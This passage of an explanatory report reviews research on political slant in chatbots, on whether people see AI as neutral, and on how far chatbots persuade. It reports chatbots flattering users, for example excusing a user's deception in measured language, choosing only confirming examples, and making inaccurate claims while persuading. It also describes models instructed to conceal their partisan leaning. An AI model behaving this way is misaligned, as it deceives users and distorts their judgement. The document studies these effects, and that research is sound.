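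The critic also had AI judges look for subtler slant in the 95 answers that remained. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers. The 15.8% in the table describes the same answers, but it is lower because a chatbot can present both sides and still favour one in its conclusion. In 21.1% of answers, GPT-5.5 failed to give right-leaning arguments substantial consideration. When the judges rated each answer as a whole, they put 67.4% left of centre, but only 10.5% solidly left. For Claude Opus 4.8, they found some preference for the left in 29.5% of answers, all of which took right-leaning views seriously.

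The judges were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, newer models from the same two companies. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 178 of the Post's 180 labels, but those labels record only which side's arguments appear in an answer. Deciding whether an answer subtly favors one side is harder. The critic checked some of the labels by hand, but he didn't compare the judges' finer scores with the opinions of Democrats and Republicans. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall made that kind of comparison in 2025, AI models were poor at predicting what people would perceive as biased.

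The Post's test is fairly close to what happens when a resident asks a chatbot for a one-sentence answer on the way into a town meeting, but it is unrealistic for someone who asks for a long explanation of a dispute. On this evidence, the resident is more likely to get only one side.

### Sweden, Denmark and criticism of leaders

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on longer texts before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and policy briefs, and phrased each combination in three ways: neutrally, calling the proposal a good idea, and calling it a bad idea. Six models each received all 24,717 requests in Swedish, for a total of 148,302. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the texts into five grades from wholly in favour to wholly against, with a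 separate category for refusals.

When requests were neutral, most of the texts by OpenAI's model were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 43 for Gemini and 9 for Grok. On 50 proposals, most of Grok's texts were one-sided in favour. No model wrote mostly against any proposal. This probably reflects how the requests were worded, because even a neutral one could ask for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

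Two of the proposals show how far the models agreed with whatever they were given. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals point in opposite political directions. Grok was more consistent, scoring −0.46 on the third gender and +1.92 on the repeal. It was also more favourable than the others to requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, banning burqas in public, and imprisoning children.

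The researchers compared the models' positions with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party and the country's largest, but Grok was almost as close to the conservative Moderates. Within each model, none of the differences in closeness to the parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma said the models often end up towards the middle of Swedish politics.

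The party comparison is less informative about balanced models than it may seem. The parties' positions were always −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that scored 0 on everything would be one point from every mild position and two points from every strong one. It would be closest to whichever party had the most mild positions, even if it favoured nobody. This matters most for OpenAI's model, because it was balanced so often.

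Another reason for caution is that two people had not finished checking a sample of 540 texts when the researchers reported their results. The models also usually took the side they were asked to take, whatever their default. They argued in favour in 83 to 93% of texts when the request called a proposal a good idea, and against in at least 97% when it called the proposal a bad one.

In February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark gave chatbots the questionnaires that match voters with candidates. *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen news release about the study, reports that all the models came out at or left of the centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

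They also asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters whose opinions came from real candidates' questionnaires. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. The Red–Green Alliance is on the far left, the Moderates are centrists and Liberal Alliance is on the economic right, so this is not a simple lean to the left. The chatbots' training text, which is mostly in English, may cover some parties better than others. A Conservative voter could get poor advice for that reason alone.

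Chatbots can also be slanted in ways that don't fit the left-right divide. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports on a July study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The study found leading chatbots far more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones, which raised fears that AI could spread state censorship across borders. The finding fits Waight and colleagues' evidence that state-controlled media affect models through their training text. But a free press also publishes more criticism of its own leaders, so chatbots would have more of it to repeat even if no government had tried to influence them. A test that covers only American party disputes would miss this kind of slant.

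### Testing the model and testing the product

Like most testers, Bruinsma and colleagues reached the models through a programming interface, because it lets software send thousands of questions. Such tests leave out whatever the company adds in the finished product, unlike the Princeton audit, which used people's own ChatGPT accounts.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a chatbot's behaviour can differ between the programming interface and the ChatGPT website. The study covered delusional and conspiratorial conversations, not political slant. Another language model played a troubled user in 56 conversations of 20 turns, half through each. Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

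GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website, though the difference was smaller. So a tester can't correct for the programming interface by assuming that it always makes a model look worse.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with another project's August tests, which used the same programming interface. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. The samples were small, with 14 conversations for each model and setting, but a change that large means a slant score may go out of date without any public announcement.

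Wang, Baumann and colleagues made a broader comparison in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). Between March and May 2026, they sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the chatbot and the programming interface, within seconds of each other, with memory off and web search disabled or discouraged. Their nine benchmarks included tests of social bias and sycophancy. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the programming interface, and repeated answers were slightly more consistent.

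Wang and colleagues then tried to imitate the websites by adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the models' settings. This altered some results but didn't reliably close the gap. Part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models, since companies don't reveal exactly which version their websites use.

Even tests of a model's apparent personality give different results through the programming interface than in the products. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression? (2026)* gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and found less hostility through the interface. The researchers had expected the reverse because they thought the products might have stronger safety restrictions.

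None of these three studies measured political slant, so they can't show that the political scores are wrong. But they show that a score from the programming interface may not apply to the chatbot a resident uses. Anthropic reports results both with and without its website's system prompt, which helps, but those results still don't account for a user's earlier conversations or the pages a chatbot finds online.

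### Direction, size and differences between models

The tests agree most on the direction of the slant. In the United States, chatbots lean left on average in quizzes, in their choice of phrases, in how they describe politicians and in the arguments they select, and Democrats on average also see them as left-leaning. These methods have different weaknesses, so one faulty method can't explain the agreement. But they all use an American idea of left and right. When Röttger and colleagues ran an American test similar to the Swedish one, all the models leaned towards the Democrats. In Sweden and Denmark the results were closer to the centre, perhaps because the centre there is further left.

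How far chatbots lean depends on the question and the length of the answer. When people ask about a live dispute and allow a full answer, the stronger chatbots usually give both sides. Any remaining lean is mostly a moderate preference in emphasis or in the conclusion, and it was much more common in GPT-5.5 than in Claude Opus 4.8. Short answers and loaded questions produce more one-sided results. Anthropic's scores suggest that its newest models treat opposing requests almost equally, but the scores don't measure whether those models lean when answering an open question.

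Rankings of the companies are much less stable, as four tests from 2025 and 2026 illustrate:

| Company | Rank on four combined methods, January 2025 (1 = least slanted of 20 models) | Partisan ratings, 2025 | Even-handedness on paired requests, November 2025 | Left-only answers in the Post's test, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 (GPT-4o) | most slanted | 89% | 80% |
| Google | 19 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | least slanted | 97% | 7% |
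| Anthropic | 6 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | – | 94% | 43% |
| xAI | 2 (Grok Beta) | second most slanted | 96% | 40% |
| DeepSeek | – | near neutral | – | 70% |

Google's Gemini 1.5 models were the most slanted in Rozado's ranking, but later Gemini models were the most balanced in the other three tests. The tests used different methods and different versions of Gemini, so the whole change can't be attributed to Google. OpenAI's models looked more slanted than Google's in those three tests, but in a test in Sweden where the models wrote full-length texts, OpenAI's model was the most balanced of the six.

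Grok is the hardest to place. American raters saw xAI's models as left-leaning in 2025, and Grok 4.3 still gave more left-only than right-only answers in the Post's test. But it gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, and on transgender rights it gave only the right-leaning side, which matches Musk's public position. In Sweden it also took more conservative positions than the other models on gender, migration and crime. Averaging these results might put Grok near the centre, but a group discussing immigration would get clearly slanted advice. A council choosing a chatbot would learn more from putting its own questions to the finished product, with answers as long as residents are likely to read, than from any company's overall score.

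## Do people take AI advice to be neutral, and can they tell when it is not?

A resident who asks a chatbot about the main street the night before a town meeting has no slant score to consult, so she can judge whether the answer is neutral only from that one answer and what she already believes about machines.

### What people expect from a machine

The *machine heuristic* is a mental shortcut, the assumption that a machine is more objective and consistent than a person. Researchers measure it by asking how much people agree with statements such as "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs", from *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*. As the title indicates, the chatbots in that experiment persuaded people despite being perceived as AI, without help from the heuristic.

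Other work also finds evidence of this heuristic. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Vicente and colleagues in which people saw medical decision aids as objective and impartial even when the aids reproduced biases from their training data. It also cites Li, who found that people think self-interest and bad intentions influence algorithms' decisions less than human decisions. This belief is reasonable, but a source can be biased without having any motive of its own.

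The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reports that people often prefer algorithms for analysis and prediction but are less willing to accept them in criminal justice or moral judgement, partly because they think machines lack empathy and moral understanding. People may also stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a few mistakes. A town meeting needs both analysis and moral judgement, so the heuristic alone doesn't predict whether residents would welcome an AI.

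Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 German adults in February 2025. Each respondent read short descriptions of six out of 12 tasks in an online deliberation, such as choosing participants, summarising contributions, checking facts and flagging disruptive behaviour. The researchers randomly attributed three of the six to AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality they expected in terms of fairness, trust, room for different views, whether people like them would be heard, and how easily the process would identify the best policy.

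Respondents expected lower quality when AI did the task, with 47.5% rating it above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 56.9% when humans did it. They were also less willing to take part (40.0%, compared with 47.4%). Both differences were about 0.3 points on the seven-point scales, which is small compared with the variation between respondents. Among the 761 people who had turned down at least one AI-run session, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason.

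The results only partly fit the distinction between calculation and moral judgement. Respondents rated AI about as highly as humans for fact-checking, but they were especially reluctant to let it summarise contributions or combine opinions, which are also ways of processing information. Perhaps they worried about being misrepresented. The preference for humans was weaker among respondents who thought AI could develop a sense of humour, consciousness or morals, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people valued AI for being unlike a human.

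None of the respondents used an AI in the experiment. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch see this as a strength, because most people invited to a citizens' assembly will also have to decide whether to attend based on a description. But the quality score doesn't isolate neutrality. Someone could think an AI impartial and still expect people like her to go unheard. Wariness before a meeting also doesn't show how people will judge a particular answer once they have read it.

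### Flattery that sounds like an outside opinion

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts, where people often ask an outsider because a friend might take their side. They first measured how often 11 language models approved of what the user had done or planned to do. Among replies that clearly approved or disapproved, the models approved 49% more often than humans did on average.

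The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was 0% by design. The models approved of the writer's behavior in 51% of these cases. The models included GPT-4o and others that are now well behind the leading ones, so the rate may differ for current chatbots.

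Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected that strangers on a forum are a poor comparison, because people flatter each other in real life too (exchange quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right comparison depends on the role people give the AI. Many users want a neutral outside opinion, so a stranger with no stake in the quarrel is a reasonable standard. Cheng and colleagues agreed that a close friend might respond differently. But a chatbot that flatters no more than a friend would still disappoint someone who wanted a neutral opinion.

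In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot set either to take their side or to disapprove.

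After the live conversation, people whose chatbot had taken their side felt more in the right than the others did, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, an omission that is hard to notice for people thinking only about their own side.

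People did not seem to recognise the flattery as bias. *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Stanford's news report on the study, says that participants described the flattering and the critical AI as objective at the same rate. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on what people chose to mention in written comments. About 7% of those who had received approval mentioned the AI's objectivity or lack of bias, compared with 8% of those who had received criticism. These small percentages can't show that everyone else saw the two as equally objective. But some people did describe an AI that was echoing them as fair or unbiased.

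The wording of the replies may have made them seem neutral. According to Stanford's report, the models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model called it "unconventional" and suggested that it came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The reply excuses the deception, but a reader could easily mistake its measured tone for detachment.

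### Does believing in an AI's objectivity make people easier to sway?

In the second experiment, with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues asked participants how objective they thought the adviser was. The gap between people who had read approval and people who had read criticism was wider among those who considered the adviser more objective. In simplified form, the researchers' statistical model was

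rightness = *a* + *bS* + *cO* + *d*(*S* × *O*)

Here *S* is 1 for an approving reply and 0 for a critical one, and *O* is how objective the person thought the adviser was. The effect of approval is *b* + *dO*, so *d* is how much that effect changes for each unit increase in *O*. The estimated *d* was 0.72 for feeling in the right and −0.52 for willingness to repair the relationship.

The experiment can't establish that believing an adviser is objective makes people more vulnerable to its flattery, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but only measured the belief. People might have called an adviser objective because they already agreed with it. Those convinced by an approving reply would then rate both the adviser's objectivity and their own rightness highly, while those convinced by a critical reply would also call the adviser objective but feel less in the right. So even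 if the belief had no effect, the difference in how right the two groups felt would be widest among people who gave high objectivity ratings, as the researchers found.

Researchers could separate the explanations by randomly telling some people that an adviser is impartial and others that it tends to side with whoever asks, then showing everyone the same reply. Cheng and colleagues did something close to this in the same experiment, telling some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all of the replies. If the machine heuristic makes flattery more powerful, approval should have had a larger effect when people thought it came from an AI.

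The label made no significant difference to how far the replies changed people's judgement of the conflict. But people trusted the adviser more when they were told it was human, especially its integrity, where the gap was about one point, and they rated the same text as better. Like the German respondents, they were wary of AI, but this did not make them noticeably less susceptible to its replies. Residents should know when they are using a chatbot, but a council can't assume that a clear label will make them discount a slanted answer.

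Making the replies sound less human didn't help either. In the first experiment, approval affected people's judgement of the conflict about equally whether the researchers wrote the reply in a warm, friendly style or a plain, machine-like one. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and morally dogmatic. People can know that chatbots flatter and still believe that a particular reply is fair.

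### Neutral replies that read as approval

Cheng and colleagues did not include a group that received neutral replies. They reported that when they tried such replies, people often read them as approving. Suppose a resident writes, "I told my neighbour she was selfish for opposing the closure. What should I say at the meeting?" A chatbot that replies with three talking points has expressed no opinion about the insult, but because it didn't object, the resident may reasonably conclude that it saw nothing wrong.

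Even the people checking the replies for the researchers could not reliably tell implied approval from neutrality, though they could tell open approval from open disapproval. So a chatbot that expresses no opinion can still leave a user more confident in her own. Political questions that contain an assumption pose the same difficulty. If someone asks how to stop the council from ruining the town, a reply that only lists the steps for filing an objection may seem to accept that the council is ruining it.

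Without a neutral group, the experiments also can't show how much of each difference came from approval making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. The live chatbot that disapproved did so whatever the person had done, so the comparison was between two one-sided advisers. People still rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to that adviser.

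### Slant for and against the reader

On political questions, the side a chatbot takes strongly affects whether people think it is biased. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, then had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to validate the person's opinion and another to question it and introduce other perspectives. A third discussed gun control without special instructions, and a fourth talked about owning cats and dogs, for comparison.

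The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the topics to abortion, immigration and universal health care. Across the experiments, people saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

People were right that the disagreeing chatbot was one-sided, since the researchers had told it to challenge them. But the agreeable chatbot was one-sided too. A supporter and an opponent of gun control who each talked to it would have heard opposite cases, and each would probably have thought the chatbot was fair. The hostile media effect would widen the difference.

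Stray and colleagues also found that people tended to miss the bias in answers that argued only for their own side. But in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Democrats noticed a left slant in most companies' models. This may be because they saw two answers side by side and could notice what one had left out. The models also didn't adapt to each reader, so some answers were probably further left than the Democrats reading them.

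The agreeable chatbots changed opinions slightly. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that they made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. The disagreeing chatbots reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, even though people dismissed them as biased. The uninstructed GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity, which suggests that it was less one-sided on gun control by default than when instructed to agree.

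The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or challenged the person. People who heard agreement ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who heard disagreement, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

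This makes the slant harder to detect. A user can learn to ignore "What a thoughtful question!", but someone who checks each claim about gun deaths and finds it correct may conclude that the answer is neutral.

### How confidence grows without new information

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how true examples can mislead someone who reasons well. The study used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, in which participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess "numbers that increase by two", but in this version the rule was that all three numbers are even.

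If a chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12, the example fits both the person's guess and the real rule, so it can't show her which is right. The sequence 2, 8, 14 would show that her guess was wrong. A chatbot that chooses only examples that fit both never says anything false, but she learns nothing about her mistake.

The mathematics uses Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person should update a belief after seeing evidence. Suppose she starts out considering two rules equally likely. Rule A allows any even numbers, and rule B allows only even numbers that increase by two. For simplicity, assume one in ten examples drawn from rule A increases by two, while every example drawn from rule B does.

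She guesses B, and the chatbot gives her the example 8, 10, 12. That example was ten times as likely under B as under A, so her belief in B should rise from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. After a second such example, it reaches 99%. If the real rule is A, she has become almost certain of something false by reasoning correctly from true examples. If the chatbot had drawn both examples from the real rule, there would have been a 99% chance that at least one contradicted B.

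Now imagine many people in her position, half of whom guess B and half A, with the chatbot giving each person an example drawn from their own guess. Those who guess B move to 91%. Among those who guess A, one in ten sees an example that increases by two and also moves to 91%, while the rest see a counterexample and drop to zero. The average belief in B is then 0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.91, which is 50%, exactly where it started. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds in general. If *h* is a rule, *d*₀ the first evidence and *d*₁ the chatbot's example, then

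E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

where the average is over people's guesses and the examples that follow from them. The group as a whole has learned nothing, although its members may have become much surer of opposite conclusions.

The argument depends on people treating the examples as a fair sample. If the woman knew that the chatbot chose examples to fit her guess, she should ignore the sequence 8, 10, 12, because it would be equally likely under either rule. In this model, the chatbot's agreement makes her more confident only because she mistakenly believes it is neutral. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a similar mathematical model, in which each agreeable reply slightly raises the user's confidence and leads her to propose a bolder version of the idea.

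Batista and Griffiths tested their account with 557 people, who each made three guesses and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After each of the first two guesses, GPT-5.1 supplied another sequence. The researchers varied its instructions, and in one condition replaced its choices with a fixed list of random even numbers.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
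|---|---|---|
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the uninstructed chatbot. They also lost most of their confidence, which was appropriate because most of their early guesses were wrong. In a fifth condition, the researchers told the chatbot to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, but not how to choose examples. In that condition, 11.8% of participants found the rule, no worse than with the uninstructed chatbot. The selection of information seems to have mattered more than the praise, as in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment.

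The evidence on discovery is weaker than the fivefold difference suggests, because the researchers had not planned that comparison. They had planned to compare sequences that fitted people's guesses with sequences that contradicted them, and there the difference in discovery was 5.7 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The same comparison showed a clear difference in confidence. Contradicting sequences may have helped less than random numbers because a sequence such as 2, 8, 14 rules out "increases by two" but still suggests another rule that is too narrow, such as equal steps.

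The puzzle is also much simpler than a political dispute, and participants had no strong feelings about even numbers. But a resident who believes that closing streets kills shops could easily have the same problem. If she asks a chatbot for examples of towns where trade fell after streets closed, it can give her several real ones. Each one may make her more certain, although the chatbot would have found examples for her neighbour's opposite theory just as readily.

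### What a rating of "neutral" can show

Suppose a council surveys residents who used its chatbot, and 90% call it neutral. The council has learned that these residents are unlikely to reject the chatbot's advice as partisan, which is useful if it wants people to keep using it. But the survey doesn't show that the answers were balanced, because a chatbot might get the same rating by telling drivers that a road closure was foolish and cyclists that it was overdue.

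The council could tell the two apart by showing residents each other's answers. Drivers who read what the chatbot told cyclists would quickly notice if it had left out their own case. This is why both camps rate the same text under Stray's rule.

A low rating is ambiguous too. If drivers call an answer biased, it may have left out the four extra minutes on their journeys, or it may have accurately reported an injury forecast they didn't want to hear. The council would have to check the answer against the traffic study to find out which.

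## How far does AI input move what individuals think?

A slanted answer does little harm if its readers keep their old opinions. Researchers measure the change by asking people what they think about an issue before and after they talk to a chatbot. The results depend heavily on the chatbot's instructions. When researchers tell a model to argue for one side, people typically move about ten percentage points towards that side. When they leave the model as it is, the shift is about two points in one experiment and too small to detect in another.

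### Obscure laws and a city budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats responded to three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. (Jillian Fisher also led the work arguing that AI cannot be politically neutral.) Hidden instructions told the model to respond as "a radical left US Democrat", "a radical right US Republican" or "a neutral US citizen". They also told the partisan versions which position to take and to avoid words such as "liberal" that would reveal their leanings. Participants didn't know that the model might be biased.

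In the opinion task, participants rated their support for two little-known policies, asked the chatbot about them, and rated their support again. One was a policy that conservatives usually favour, either covenant marriage (which makes divorce harder) or the United States acting alone abroad. The other was a policy that liberals usually favour, either the Lacey Act of 1900 (a wildlife law) or zoning for apartment buildings. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the policy was, and about 6% asked for the model's opinion.

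The partisan versions still changed participants' views. Compared with people who talked to the neutral version, Democrats who talked to the conservative one became more supportive of the conservative policies, and members of both parties became less supportive of the liberal ones. The liberal version reduced support for the conservative policies in both parties. In one conversation with the conservative version, a Republican decided to support apartment zoning because it would help people who can't afford to buy a home. The AI kept replying with opponents' objections, such as traffic and falling property values, and the participant went from agreeing with the policy to strongly disagreeing.

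In the budget task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover city money among four services. They proposed a split, received the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and made a final decision. The table shows how the shares changed when people talked to a model with the opposite political leaning, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
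|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

If the city had $10 million left over, the average Democrat would have given education $570,000 less after one short conversation than before it. Some people who talked to the neutral version also changed their budgets. The Democrats' changes to education and veterans' services differed from the neutral group's by clearly more than chance would produce, but their change to public safety did not.

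The researchers also had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in these conversations. The three versions used much the same ones, such as repetition and appeals to values, but emphasised different things. The conservative version talked more about security and safety, for instance.

### Does noticing the slant help?

Fifty-four percent of the people who talked to a partisan version of the AI said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found that noticing the bias did not significantly change its effect, though people who said they knew more about AI than most seemed slightly less affected.

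Neither finding is strong, because of how the researchers tested it. In simplified form, their statistical model was

*Y* = β₀ + β₁*L* + β₂*C* + β₃*D*

where *Y* is how far a person moved in the conservative direction, *L* and *C* mark the liberal and conservative versions, and *D* is 1 if the person noticed the bias. If noticing helped people resist, they would move less to the right after talking to the conservative version and less to the left after talking to the liberal one. These two effects would largely cancel out in β₃, so it could be close to zero even if noticing had halved the model's influence. A better test would estimate the effect of noticing separately for each version.

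The result for AI knowledge has the same flaw. It comes mainly from Democrats' views of the conservative policies. Democrats who knew more about AI moved further left on those policies whichever version they used, so those who used the liberal version moved further in the direction of its bias.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a better test, in which some people were randomly chosen to receive a warning about bias. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to argue for the economists' view while remaining truthful. Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Other participants first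 read that the model's training data favoured the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's head Sam Altman with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced the model's effect by 28%.

The warned participants wrote more and argued more, but most of the persuasive effect remained. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* only measured how neutral people already thought chatbots were, and found no reliable link between that belief and how far their views moved. DiGiuseppe and Robison changed the belief themselves, so their result is better evidence that believing a source is neutral makes it more persuasive.

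However, the warnings in this experiment made people discount information that was mostly sound. If a council warns residents that its chatbot may be biased, they could give less weight to an accurate injury forecast as well as to a slanted paragraph about parking. A more specific notice might do better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its influence, and one of the notices tested showed users the chatbot's exact instructions.

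### When the neutral version moves people

Fisher and colleagues' neutral version seemed neutral by one common measure. It declined to take a position on 76% of the Political Compass questions, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one. But both Democrats and Republicans who asked it about the Lacey Act or apartment zoning became more supportive, which the researchers counted as a liberal shift. On the two conservative policies, Republicans who used it became more supportive on average and Democrats more opposed.

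The neutral version therefore fails the test of neutrality of effect, because one side gained. This doesn't mean its answers were slanted, though they may have been. The researchers had told the model to feel neutral rather than to give both sides' arguments, so GPT-3.5 might have described a conservation law much as the law's supporters would.

But the participants may also have learned something. About two thirds of the Republicans and three quarters of the Democrats had known nothing about the liberal policy they discussed. Someone who finds out that the Lacey Act punishes wildlife crime could reasonably decide to support it. The researchers suggest that conservatives might like its criminal penalties, in which case the policy was mislabeled as liberal. A third possibility is that people's answers changed because they spent a few minutes thinking about the subject. The experiment can't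 rule this out because every participant talked to an AI.

The missing comparison also affects what the experiment shows about the partisan versions because, as in Raz's example of Uruguay, the size of an influence depends on the baseline. Suppose people would have rated the Lacey Act 4 out of 7 without talking to a chatbot, and the neutral and liberal versions each raised this to 5. The liberal version would appear to have no effect when compared with the neutral one, although it had moved people by a full point. This may have happened on the two liberal policies, where the liberal version added nothing detectable to the neutral version's effect.

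### Chatbots told to persuade

Much larger experiments show how far chatbots can move people when told to argue for a position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. After conversations of about nine minutes, people were on average 9.4 points closer to the model's assigned position, on a 100-point scale, than a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

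The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values produced a smaller shift than either. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, so a chatbot doesn't need to know much about a resident to influence her.

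Human fact-checkers and AI models also checked the claims and found about 81% accurate overall. But the most persuasive settings produced about 22 claims per conversation, of which nearly 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven wrong claims, and few people would check them all. Still, the falsehoods don't seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered instead. As in the number puzzle, where true examples made people surer of a wrong rule, the model chose its facts to fit a conclusion.

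In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied elections in the United States, Canada and Poland by having people talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed voters' preferences more than video advertisements usually do. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025). In all three countries, the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, and a commentary published with the study noted that such unevenness can arise even when models are told to be truthful. Someone who asks a chatbot for the best case on each side may therefore get two cases of unequal quality.

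*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI beat skilled human persuaders, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as opinions. But the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were paid, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot.

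### Chatbots left as they are

A resident who asks ChatGPT about a street closure is usually talking to a model that hasn't been told to persuade her. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) studied a situation closer to hers before the 2024 American presidential election, when Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic candidate. In the study, 695 registered voters discussed Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Another 240 people wrote down their political thoughts without using AI.

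The researchers had not told the models to favour anyone, but all three leaned towards Biden. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates, giving Biden an average of 50.8 before the conversation and 52.4 afterwards. Compared with the people who only wrote down their thoughts, the effect was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. Biden's lead in voting intentions grew more, from 0.7 points to 4.6, because a small change was enough to turn an undecided person into a Biden voter.

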